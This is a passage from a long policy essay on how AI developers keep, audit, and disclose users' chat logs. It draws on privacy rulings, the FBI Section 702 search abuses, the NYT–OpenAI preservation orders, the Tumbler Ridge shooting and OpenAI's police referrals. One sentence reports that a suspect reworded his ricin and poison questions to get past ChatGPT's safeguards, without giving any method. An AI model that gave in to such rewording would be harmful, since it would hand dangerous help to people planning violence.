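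The analogy is stronger in one respect, because the telecoms laws excluded the content of communications, and an abuse log consists of that content. The judges in *Digital Rights Ireland* relied on the exclusion in finding that the directive didn't destroy the essence of the right to private life. The rulings would apply much more directly if a government ordered AI developers to keep everybody's chats for a month.

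The court has also directly limited how long a private company may keep data. When people were released from their remaining debts, the German credit agency SCHUFA kept the record for three years, although the public insolvency register deleted it after six months. In 2023 the court applied the legitimate-interests test and held that the agency couldn't keep the records longer than the register did. The judges could adopt the register's official deadline in that case, and no law sets one for abuse logs. But the case shows that they will examine how long a private company keeps data, as well as what it does with the data.

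### What have regulators decided about chat logs?

The most detailed decision on how a chatbot company retains data is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), conducted with the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. It examined the early versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI told the investigators that it was still developing a formal retention policy for personal information, years after releasing ChatGPT. In the meantime, it deleted conversations within 30 days if a user closed the account or turned off chat history, with exceptions for "anti-fraud, legal, or other similar purposes". It kept conversations used for training for up to three years after separating them from users' accounts.

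The federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators found that OpenAI had broken their retention rules. Under Canada's federal principles, a company's retention guidelines should include minimum and maximum periods. OpenAI then adopted a formal retention policy and schedule, and the federal commissioner treated the retention complaint as conditionally resolved. Quebec's regulator still found a breach, because OpenAI hadn't told users specifically enough, when it collected their information, why it would go on keeping it. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* says that OpenAI will send the regulators quarterly reports until it has met its commitments.

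The investigators focused on training data and didn't assess how wide the anti-fraud exception was or whether OpenAI needed an abuse log. The decision therefore supports a duty to set and publish retention periods, but not any particular period for misuse monitoring.

The report also describes laws that require companies to keep data rather than delete it. In British Columbia and Quebec, a company that uses personal information to make a decision about someone must keep that information for at least a year. If a developer bans a security tester because of a flagged chat, this rule could require it to keep the chat so that the tester can see it and challenge the ban. Deleting the text after 30 days and keeping only the score would defeat that purpose.

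Europe has produced less on this question. In November 2024, Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million over matters including its legal basis for training, its privacy notices and its failure to report a data breach. A Rome court annulled the decision in March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the judges decided the case on jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged violations. *Establish, Then Escape?* reports the court's view that Italy lost jurisdiction once the authorities recognised OpenAI's new Irish establishment, but disputes this conclusion.

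Ireland's regulator is therefore the most important one to follow. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, published on 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission said that training AI models on people's private communications does not comply with the GDPR, and that several companies had dropped plans to do so. The statement covers only training. It doesn't settle whether a developer may scan emails for misuse when a user connects an AI agent to her inbox, but the developer should expect to be asked about this, especially about correspondents who never agreed to the scanning.

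Regulators can also change what companies do without imposing a fine. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) points out that Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 led OpenAI, within weeks, to add a privacy notice and an opt-out from training. But informal pressure like this gives other companies little guidance on what the law requires, and none of the European decisions settles how long a developer may keep a log to catch misuse.

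### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices most companies under a ban on deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. If a developer promised to delete chats after 30 days and kept them for a year, the FTC could act, much as it did against Twitter and Facebook for breaking promises about how they used data. Keeping every chat for a year would not be deceptive if the developer said openly that it did so.

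Unfairness covers more practices but is harder to prove. The FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. In 2024 it brought an unfairness claim against Blackbaud, which sells software to charities, after a hacker stole former customers' data that the company had kept for years longer than it needed to. The FTC alleged that the retention was itself unfair, but Blackbaud settled, so no court ruled on the theory. The FTC would have difficulty challenging a secure log that nobody opens because it would have to identify an injury, whereas a European court would start from the retention itself.

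Some states impose their own limits. California's law is the closest American equivalent to the GDPR's combination of limits. It requires a company's "collection, use, retention, and sharing" of personal information to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose the information was collected for, or to another disclosed purpose compatible with the context. Companies must also tell people how long they intend to keep each category of information, or how they will decide. Under the state's regulations, this test depends on what an average consumer would expect, so a company can't justify a practice just by mentioning it in a long privacy policy.

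Maryland's law limits collection more strictly than most other general state privacy laws. A company may collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide or maintain a product the consumer asked for, and may collect sensitive data only when strictly necessary for that product. Most other states with general privacy laws follow Virginia, where collection must be necessary for the purpose the company disclosed. A company with a broadly worded notice can therefore collect more in Virginia than in Maryland.

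Maryland's law, like most of the others, has a security exception that may cover abuse logs. Without it, Maryland's rule would appear to threaten them, because users don't ask a chatbot to keep records of their conversations in case they misuse it. The exception allows companies to detect and respond to fraud, malicious activity and other illegal conduct, and to investigate those responsible. The processing must still be reasonably necessary and proportionate to that aim, and the company has to show that it qualifies. A Maryland court might therefore end up asking whether a developer needs 30 days of everybody's prompts, the same question that a European regulator would ask.

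These state laws mainly protect consumers. Maryland's and Virginia's exclude people acting in a commercial or employment context, so how a developer may use a bank employee's prompts depends largely on its contract with the bank. California's law also covers employees, but its regulations let a service provider use a customer's data to detect security incidents and illegal activity even if the contract doesn't mention this, which largely avoids the European dispute over who the controller is. A patient's message to a hospital's chatbot generally falls under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and the developer may use it only as its contract with the hospital allows or the law requires.

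### Child abuse material

Federal law requires online providers to keep some records. A provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit that passes reports to the police. Since 2024 the provider has also had to preserve the contents of its report for a year, up from 90 days. A large provider that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first violation and $1 million for later ones.

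The duty begins when the provider actually knows about the material. The statute expressly doesn't require providers to monitor users or search for it. OpenAI therefore chooses to scan every image from its API customers, but once an employee confirms what a scan found, the company has to report and preserve it. A ZDR contract can't override this obligation, which is a good reason for an exception limited to such material. The obligation doesn't support keeping anyone's text in case it later proves relevant to another crime.

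### Do the new AI laws require logs?

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will give developers 72 hours to report. Neither law requires developers to record users' conversations.

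Incident-reporting rules may indirectly encourage developers to monitor conversations and keep records, because a developer can't report an incident it never notices and may struggle to explain one without records. SB 53 also obliges large developers to follow their own published frameworks. If a developer chooses to say in its framework that it will monitor conversations for attempts to build weapons, the state can penalise it for failing to do so. But the developer could still write a framework under which it checks conversations with live classifiers and deletes the text.

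The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring logs, but only for particular uses. Systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that decide whether a bank customer gets a loan, must record events automatically, and companies must keep those logs for at least six months. The logs are meant to help people trace faults and check how the system behaved, and they needn't contain every word a user typed. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because somebody might misuse it. An amendment in 2026 postponed the logging duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

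The AI Act's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models require developers to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. In 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply. The code lists monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs among possible safeguards, and suggests "privacy-preserving" logging as one way to watch for problems after release. It doesn't require a full record of conversations, and the AI Act leaves the GDPR in force. So a developer that cites its safety duties to justify a 30-day log must still show that it couldn't meet them just as well by keeping less.

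## How well do limits on use hold inside the organisation that has the data?

Even if a developer keeps logs lawfully and sets sensible rules about who may open them, its employees may break those rules. Outsiders know little about how often this happens with AI conversations, but social networks and American intelligence agencies have longer track records. Both collected personal data in the name of security, then used or searched some of it in ways they shouldn't have.

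These cases became public because something went wrong, so they can't show how often use limits fail. They are more useful for learning why a limit failed and what, if anything, fixed it.

### Phone numbers at Twitter and Facebook

In 2013 Twitter began asking users for a phone number or email address to protect their accounts. It used these details to reset passwords, unlock accounts and send login codes, but it also matched them with data that advertisers already had or had obtained from data brokers, so that advertisers could target particular people. According to the FTC, more than 140 million users gave Twitter their details between 2014 and 2019 after it told them this would help secure their accounts. In 2022 Twitter agreed to pay a $150 million penalty.

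Twitter told users it wanted their phone numbers for security and didn't mention that it would also use them for advertising. It hadn't explicitly promised not to, but the FTC treated the omission as deception, and as a breach of a 2011 order that barred Twitter from misrepresenting how it protected private information.

Twitter's users could hardly have noticed that it was targeting ads with phone numbers they had given for security, because those ads looked like any others. The practice became public when Twitter disclosed it in 2019, according to Pixel Envy's *FTC Fines Twitter $150 Million for Using Security Features for Targeted Advertising*. By then it had gone on for about six years. Silicon UK's *Twitter Fined $150 Million For Sharing User Telephone Numbers* reports that Twitter called the misuse unintentional. If that is true, nobody decided to break the limit, and a well-meaning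 AI developer could make the same mistake.

Facebook's case was larger and covered much more than phone numbers. The FTC (2019) obtained a $5 billion penalty after accusing the company of violating a 2012 order by deceiving users about their control over their data. Under the new order, Facebook can't use phone numbers for advertising if it obtained them specifically for security. But World Privacy Forum's *Highlights of the FTC and DOJ Facebook complaint and order* quotes a clause that leaves Facebook free to use a number it obtained separately. Whether Facebook can use a number for advertising therefore depends on how it got the number, and nobody can check compliance unless Facebook has recorded where each one came from. An AI developer has the same problem when one conversation is stored in a user's history, an abuse log and a set of training data.

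After the use limit failed, the FTC also made Twitter offer ways of logging in that don't require a phone number, such as authentication apps, so that users could avoid handing over their numbers.

### The FBI's searches of intercepted messages

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), passed in 2008, lets the government compel American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. Intelligence agencies also receive messages from Americans who were in touch with those foreigners, and they protect these Americans partly by restricting later searches of the collected messages.

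An FBI agent who searches the data for an American's name or email address must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and keep the search narrow. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works largely in secret, reviews these rules every year. Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division audit the FBI's searches and must report violations to the court.

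The fullest public history is the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025). For several years the auditors found no significant problems, but from about 2016 they found more and more improper searches, many by staff who misunderstood the rule. The FBI's software made this worse by letting an agent run a long list of names as one "batch job" with a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of violations. In 2018 the court held that the FBI's procedures, as its staff applied them, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches.

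The court also objected that the FBI, unlike the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), didn't make its staff write down why they expected a search for an American to turn up foreign intelligence. This made it harder for the auditors to check FBI agents' reasons.

In 2019 the FBI began asking agents for a justification before showing them the results, but they could pick one from a drop-down menu. The violations continued, and agents improperly searched for people arrested around the protests of summer 2020, for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and for members of Congress. Some didn't know they were searching intercepted messages, because the software included them by default. Since 2018 the FBI had also needed the court's permission to read the results of certain searches made only to find evidence of a crime. By September 2021 it had never asked, although the Justice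 Department had reported several violations. The court called the FBI's problems "substantial and persistent".

The changes that followed were more practical, and the number of searches fell steeply. The table's figures for the first two periods come from the Dayton Daily News. The rest come from the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies.

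| Twelve months to November | FBI searches for Americans | Main changes during the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Software excludes Section 702 data unless the agent opts in; a lawyer must approve batches of 100 or more; agents must explain each search in their own words |
| 2022 | 119,383 | The FBI's deputy director must approve searches about politicians and journalists |
| 2023 | 57,094 | A lawyer must approve every batch; agents must write the explanation before searching; repeated negligence can cost an agent access |
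| 2024 | 5,518 | A new law requires approval for nearly every search for an American and an audit of each one, and bans most searches made only to find evidence of a crime |
| 2025 | 7,413 | No comparable change |

The first figure makes the improvement look larger than it was, because about 1.9 million of those searches concerned potential victims of attempted cyberattacks in one investigation. Without them, the number still fell from about a million to 119,383 in a year. But several officials told the inspector general that agents might now be avoiding searches they ought to run, and so missing threats. A developer that made its reviewers afraid to open flagged conversations would have the same problem.

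The audits are better evidence. In the year after the new law took effect in April 2024, auditors reviewed about 9,089 searches that the FBI had labelled as concerning Americans and found 127 violations. Only 18 were searches made without a good enough factual reason, and 37 were typing errors. In 2022 and 2023 together, auditors had found several thousand improper searches, including labelling mistakes, although they had examined only a fraction of the total. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that the widespread improper searching of a few years earlier appeared to have stopped, but thought one year too short to show that the improvement would last. The Office relied on the auditors' legal judgements and did not assess individual searches itself.

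### The searches nobody counted

Those audits covered searches that the FBI had recorded as searches for Americans. In August 2024, according to the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance, Justice Department overseers learned of a "filtering" tool whose searches the FBI wasn't counting or tracking. Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) explains that an agent chose an FBI case file or a monitored account, such as a phone number or email address, and could then review the messages of people in contact with foreign targets. The Justice Department found that choosing a person started a new search of the raw data, although the tool appeared only to sort the results of earlier searches. The FBI switched the tool off, but the government didn't have enough records to work out whether the searches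 made with it had followed the rules.

In March 2026 the court reportedly found the FBI using a second, similar tool without tracking or auditing the searches. So the Brennan Center (2026) argues that the official totals for 2024 and 2025 are too low, and that nobody knows the true number. The American Prospect (2026) reported that the court had ordered the agencies to re-engineer their filter tools. But the court also allowed the surveillance to continue for another year, according to VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), citing WIRED.

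The public can't read that ruling. The government had 180 days to review it for release, and in September Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the deadline had passed. EPIC, an American privacy group, sued for the ruling's release on 24 November. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026 and Congress is arguing about renewing it, but collection continues under the court's March approval (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026).

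Supporters of use limits can fairly cite this history, because an agency that had searched for thousands of political donors without good reason changed its software and habits, and recorded violations fell sharply without any cut in collection. Critics can reply that the repair took at least five years from the first rise in violations, even though the agency answered to a special court and full-time auditors, and that some searches still went uncounted. An AI developer with a 30-day log would replace its contents about 60 times in five years, so most of the people affected would never get a remedy.

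### What made the limits hold or fail

Twitter's users and the campaign donors couldn't see what had happened to their data. Only someone with access to internal records could have caught the breach, and sometimes those records didn't exist. With the FBI's filter tool, for example, even the government's own lawyers couldn't judge the old searches without records. A use limit therefore depends on whether the system automatically records each use and the reason for it.

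Changes to the FBI's software made more difference than instructions to agents. Once its systems left intercepted messages out of searches by default, agents could no longer search them by accident. After lawyers began approving batches of searches, the auditors' 2023 reviews found no large batches that broke the search standard. The federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) also found that prior approval had helped reduce violations.

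But software can enforce a rule only if the relevant facts are entered correctly. The FBI's system blocks a search if the agent admits that its only purpose is to find evidence of a crime, but it can't tell whether the agent is being honest. It also relies on the agent to state whether the search concerns an American. When auditors checked 10,667 searches labelled as concerning foreigners, they found 64 that concerned Americans. In another seven searches, an agent correctly wrote on the approval form that they concerned the news media and needed the deputy director's consent. The lawyer who handled the form didn't remind the agent to get that consent, the agent didn't mark the searches as sensitive in the system, and the searches went ahead.

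Someone outside the team that uses the data also has to check how it is used. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General credits oversight with bringing the FBI's past problems to light. Much of that oversight came from lawyers in the same department as the FBI who didn't run its investigations and had to report what they found to a court. The FBI's own audit office was in a less secure position. It consistently had more than a dozen vacancies, and in 2025 the FBI told staff that the office would lose its separate status and its senior post. In Twitter's case, a legal order was in force throughout the misuse, which suggests that an order isn't enough unless somebody checks for the particular use it forbids.

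How well a limit on use holds also depends on who can change it. The FBI can't loosen its search procedures without going back to the court, and some advocacy groups want agents to need a warrant too, which would leave individual decisions to a judge. But Congress can loosen the limits on data the agencies already hold, and temporary safeguards can expire. The 2024 law that tightened searches also added international drug trafficking to the purposes for which agencies may collect and search, and its requirement that the Justice Department audit every search for an American was due to expire by April 2026.

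### Promises about human review

AI developers publish a lot about who may read conversations but little about whether their employees follow those rules. Microsoft's rules are most like the FBI's later ones, because a manager must approve each access. OpenAI says it logs every access to ChatGPT conversations, and Anthropic keeps a tamper-proof access log for its most capable models. These controls are sensible, and the FBI lacked some of them when its problems began.

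The companies' published terms don't disclose how many conversations employees opened last year, what share they opened without a valid reason, or what happened to the employees who did so. The terms also don't name an outsider who checks the access logs against the permitted reasons. A large business customer can often obtain an auditor's confidential report on a supplier's security controls, while a consumer usually has only the privacy policy. The auditor's report may show that a manager must approve access, without showing whether managers approve requests too easily.

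Developers could publish such figures while revealing very little to attackers. Even American intelligence agencies publish a yearly count of the FBI's searches for information about Americans, and explain how they count them. Anthropic already reports how many accounts it bans. It could also report how many conversations its staff opened, how many of these a classifier had flagged beforehand, and how many reviews its auditors judged improper.

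A count would also have to include indirect access to conversations. The rules were not applied to the FBI's filter tool because it seemed to be sorting old results when it was actually running new searches. A similar gap can easily arise at an AI company. Suppose a developer forbids staff to read unflagged chats but lets them ask a model which users have recently discussed leaving a violent husband, and why. An employee could learn nearly everything that matters about the woman in the earlier example without opening her conversation. A rule on "human review" should therefore cover summaries, search results and answers from a model, as well as the text itself.

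### Promises about training

Users would find it very hard to tell whether developers had broken their promises about training. A customer could put a distinctive invented phrase in her chats and later test whether a new model can complete it. If it could, she would have good evidence of a breach, but if it couldn't, that would prove almost nothing, because models don't memorise most of what they train on.

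A developer could enforce the promise in software by labelling each conversation with the user's choice and having the training system reject any that lack permission. The label would have to stay with every copy, as Facebook, under its order, must keep the source of each phone number with every copy. The companies' terms describe the user's choice in detail but don't cover how the training system applies it or whether anyone outside the company has tested this.

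The company can also easily rewrite a use limit. Schneier predicted that companies would loosen such rules once they had the data, and Anthropic's 2025 change to its training terms partly fits that prediction. To its credit, Anthropic didn't open its whole archive of old chats to training, but that was its own decision, and no outside body had to approve the new terms.

Flagged chats are closer to Twitter's phone numbers, because Anthropic keeps them for safety and has since added safety research to their permitted uses. Unlike Twitter, Anthropic discloses the added use, so it isn't the same wrong. But a user whose innocent question triggers a classifier can't opt out of that use.

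### The FTC's demands in 2026

The FTC may soon know more than the public does. In *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), CBS News reported that the agency had confirmed sending both companies subpoenas, or legal demands for evidence. It is investigating possible violations of consumer protection law and reportedly wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. In *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), Axios reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said it had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies.

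The FTC can demand internal records that no user could obtain. If it compared the companies' privacy policies with their access logs and training records, it could check whether the companies kept promises that outsiders now have to take on trust. But the FTC seems to be asking mainly about safety incidents, and a subpoena isn't a finding that anyone did wrong.

The inquiry might matter most if it ended in an order, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Twitter and Facebook paid their large penalties after violating earlier orders. An order could also require regular outside assessments and prevent the company from making some changes to the rules on its own. The agency would still have to examine the right practices, as Twitter's six years of misuse show.

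### Can anyone check that nothing was stored?

Defenders of use limits can reply that collection limits are hard to verify too. A bank with zero data retention (ZDR) can't search the developer's servers for stray copies of its prompts. An auditor could send distinctive test prompts through a ZDR account and look for them in the developer's storage. Finding one would prove a breach, but finding none wouldn't rule one out, because there could be copies in places the auditor didn't search, and a developer that knew about the test could treat that account with special care.

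Accidental storage is probably a greater danger than a secret archive. Digi, the Hungarian internet provider, forgot to delete a test database. An engineer at an AI company could switch on detailed logging to trace a fault and forget to switch it off, and the bank might never find out. A promise not to store prompts therefore needs automatic checks and outside audits as much as a promise not to read them does.

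However, a limit on use can be easier to break on purpose than a limit on collection. A company that wanted to keep a secret log would need storage, software and several engineers to maintain it, any of whom might report it. A single employee who already has access may be able to read stored conversations improperly without anyone's help.

Breaches of a collection limit also tend to expose less data than breaches of a use limit. If a forgotten setting stored the bank's prompts for three days, a thief or a curious employee could read three days of them. Someone who bypassed the rules on a default API log could read up to 30 days of prompts, and someone who did the same with ChatGPT's chat history could perhaps read several years of them.

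The FBI's case supports this point even though Section 702 relies heavily on use limits. The FBI receives data on only about 3% of the programme's targets, those relevant to its full national security investigations, and its agents can't search the data other agencies hold. In 2023 the FBI also removed intercepted messages from a database that agents used to search many sources at once. Agents could then no longer use that database to read an American's intercepted messages, whatever mistakes they made in it.

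## What happens when courts, police or thieves reach for the logs?

A developer can promise only how it and its staff will behave, so its privacy policy doesn't bind a thief who steals the logs. American police can get the text of a user's conversations with a search warrant, and a name or payment record with a subpoena, which is easier to obtain. In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant records from the other, and a judge can order the other side not to destroy them. The developer can fight such an order, but if it loses, it has to comply, even if it told its users otherwise.

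Developers also give conversations to the police voluntarily, under exceptions they wrote into their own terms. The use limit allows these disclosures, but the developer loses control of a conversation once the police have it.

### The New York Times case

In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, saying the company had copied millions of its articles to train its models. Other news publishers brought similar claims. The publishers wanted to see ChatGPT's answers, which might show it reproducing their articles, and they suspected that people who used it to get around a paywall were especially likely to delete their conversations.

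On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would have deleted, and to store them separately, until the court decided otherwise. The order applied even if the user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. It covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and API customers without zero data retention. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or the version for universities.

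So the order affected consumers most. If the woman who asked about tracking software on her phone had asked ChatGPT that summer and then deleted the chat, OpenAI would have had to keep a copy. A hospital with ZDR was unaffected, since OpenAI had no stored text to preserve. One ChatGPT user tried to intervene, arguing that the order amounted to mass surveillance. Judge Wang rejected the argument because a private company was keeping its own data for a lawsuit and no law enforcement agency was involved.

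OpenAI objected to the order, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. The duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the parties that the court approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved, and to keep saving logs from certain accounts linked to the publishers. It said only a small, audited legal and security team could open the preserved data.

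By then the parties were arguing about a different set of chats. The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations and OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant chats, but in November 2025 Judge Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million after removing details that identified users. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case. Judge Stein upheld this order too, in January 2026, reasoning that users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phone calls are secretly recorded.

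The sample came from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024. Business accounts and the API were again left out.

The court still gave these users some protection. Under a confidentiality order, the publishers' lawyers and experts may use the chats only for the lawsuit, so a court's use limit replaced OpenAI's. Removing names is a weaker safeguard. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries with numbers in place of users' names, and within days New York Times reporters had identified a 62-year-old widow in Georgia from her searches. Anyone could try this with AOL's data, which was on the open web, but a lawyer who tried it with the ChatGPT sample would risk punishment by the court.

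The publishers have continued the dispute over the logs by asking the court to sanction OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They accuse OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search for their content. An accusation like this gives a company that expects to be sued a reason to delete less than it promises in its privacy policy.

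The court has not yet decided the main question, whether training on the articles was lawful. ABC News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026) reported in September that the US government had sided with OpenAI. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that, as of early November, the publishers were waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which would decide some or all of the case without a trial. None of the people who wrote the 20 million chats is a party to the case.

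### How OpenAI decides whether to call the police

News stories in August 2025, such as Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*, made it widely known that OpenAI reports threats against other people to the police. When users talk about hurting themselves, ChatGPT steers them towards help instead.

OpenAI added in April 2026 that when reviewers escalate a case that may involve serious harm, staff assess the risk against structured criteria and consult mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. The company calls its criteria for an "imminent and credible risk" flexible, because someone planning an attack may never tell ChatGPT the target, means and date.

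That flexibility is sensible, since few attackers would write out a complete plan, but it makes the rule harder to check. An auditor could tell fairly easily whether a conversation named a victim and a date, but would have much more trouble deciding whether a reviewer was right to find a "credible" risk without either.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five children aged 12 and 13 at her former school before killing herself. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises reporting by the *Guardian*, says OpenAI had first flagged her conversations about gun violence eight months earlier, in June 2025.

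OpenAI's staff reviewed the conversations and the company banned her account, but it did not tell the police. She opened a second account. British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that the review team recommended contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and that company leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, overruled them. The province bases that claim on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*. No court has tested the allegations, and the public still doesn't know what she wrote or how ChatGPT answered.

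Later that February, OpenAI told Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that it had changed its referral rules and would report such an account under the new ones. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* quotes Altman's apology to the town in April, in which he said he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". OpenAI also described its monitoring that month, including steps against a banned user's other accounts and against attempts to open new ones, though Futurism noted that the description didn't mention Tumbler Ridge.

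British Columbia sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 21 September, seeking damages and an order for further changes to how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. Victims and their families have brought similar claims in California, and OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of them, arguing that they should be heard in British Columbia.

In *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, Weichel (2026) quotes the province's claim in its filing that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". It could have, but nobody can know what the police would have done in June with some alarming messages, or whether it would still have mattered the following February. OpenAI's monitoring did find the first account and bring it to people's attention. More logging would not have changed what happened next, because the company already had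 the conversations and decided not to call the police about them. The second account is a better argument for keeping records, since a company can recognise a banned user who returns only if it has kept some information about her.

The province also asked OpenAI for the shooter's chats, and the company refused. A use limit can therefore hold against a government request without a court order, but OpenAI will have to produce the chats if a judge orders it to. In this case, the limit may protect OpenAI, which is being sued over what the chats contain, at least as much as it protects the user, who is dead.

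### How often conversations reach the authorities

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It disclosed the figure on 30 October in a post that also announced a regular community safety report. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) and *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) both report that the first edition, covering the second half of 2026, is due in early 2027.

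For now, the public has only the total number of referrals. Rijo points out that OpenAI didn't say which countries or agencies received them, how many concerned a threat to a particular person, how many led to an arrest, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and links to two news stories as support.

Government requests are better documented. OpenAI publishes counts of them every six months. In its figures, "content" means what a user typed or uploaded and what the model produced, and "non-content" means details such as a name, email address or payment record. The 2025 figures come from OpenAI's report on that half-year, and the 2026 figures come from its *Trust & transparency* page.

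| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Requests where OpenAI disclosed data | Accounts disclosed | Received, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 224 | 146 | 307 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 62 | 84 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 1 | 28 |

American national security requests are counted separately, and the law allows companies to publish only a range. For the second half of 2025, OpenAI reported 0 to 249 requests, affecting 0 to 249 accounts.

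These numbers are small for a service as large as ChatGPT, but they are rising fast. Requests for content almost doubled from one half-year to the next, and the other two kinds nearly tripled. In 2025, OpenAI handed over data in 83% of the content cases but in only one of the ten emergencies. Police usually bring a judge-approved warrant when they request content, whereas in an emergency the company itself decides whether the danger is real.

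OpenAI's own decisions now seem to bring more users to the attention of the police than warrants do. Governments made about 73 requests for content per quarter in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI made more than 200 referrals on its own initiative in the third quarter. The comparison is imperfect because the periods differ and some referrals probably lead to warrants that appear in the count of requests. OpenAI also made 126,597 reports of child abuse material in the first half of 2026, which the law requires once a company knows of such material.

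### A warning or a watch?

Two of OpenAI's referrals have become public in some detail. In one, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT in March 2026 that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He listed places she often went, described waiting for her in a car park, and said he had bought several guns. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Flags Former Goldman Sachs Analyst's ChatGPT Murder Threats* (2026) reported that OpenAI flagged the conversations and that a referral to the FBI led to his arrest. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reported that he later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, two of them with an electronic tag. His lawyer said he had never owned the guns.

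The other man, a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, wrote to ChatGPT for almost two months about killing his eight-year-old son, attacking other people and then dying himself. He asked about poisons, including ricin, and the police say he reworded his questions to get past ChatGPT's safeguards. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's authorities. Police arrested him on 19 June, a day before what they believed was his deadline for killing the boy. BBC News Mundo's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026) reports that police found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope on his property. A court released him after 54 days in custody because of delays in the investigation, and prosecutors have not charged him.

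Supporters of monitoring can reasonably say that both cases justify it. A woman and a child may be alive because a company read what somebody typed, and few people would want the company to have ignored it. After Tumbler Ridge, a developer also has to expect that courts and the public will blame it if it doesn't pass on a warning it had.

Civil libertarians can cite the same cases. The Brazilian's lawyer says his client was talking nonsense to a chatbot, and that if this is a crime, everyone will go to prison. Under Brazilian law, planning a crime is normally not an offence until someone starts to carry it out. The man may have been dangerous, lonely or both, and the police are still examining his phone to see whether he took any real steps, such as contacting the hired killer he mentioned to ChatGPT.

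According to Rijo, the lawyer complains that OpenAI gave police the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. A threat can look different beside the answer that prompted it, and experts interviewed in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) stressed the importance of examining the full conversation. A developer could make it a rule to send both sides, which would be fairer to the suspect but would also disclose more about him.

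The case also went through the FBI to Brazil's Justice Ministry and then to a state police force, and OpenAI's terms bound none of them. This route worked as intended for an alleged plot to kill a child. It could also carry a dissident's messages to a government that calls protest terrorism, and the developer could do little to prevent that after the first disclosure.

Monitoring for misuse could also become general surveillance of users. Classifiers scan everyone's chats so that the company can find a few hundred people a quarter. OpenAI's criteria for referral are looser than they were before Tumbler Ridge, and the next missed attack will create pressure to loosen them again. Developers face pressure mostly to report more, because victims' families may sue a developer that reports too little, while people the police question by mistake are more likely to keep quiet about it.

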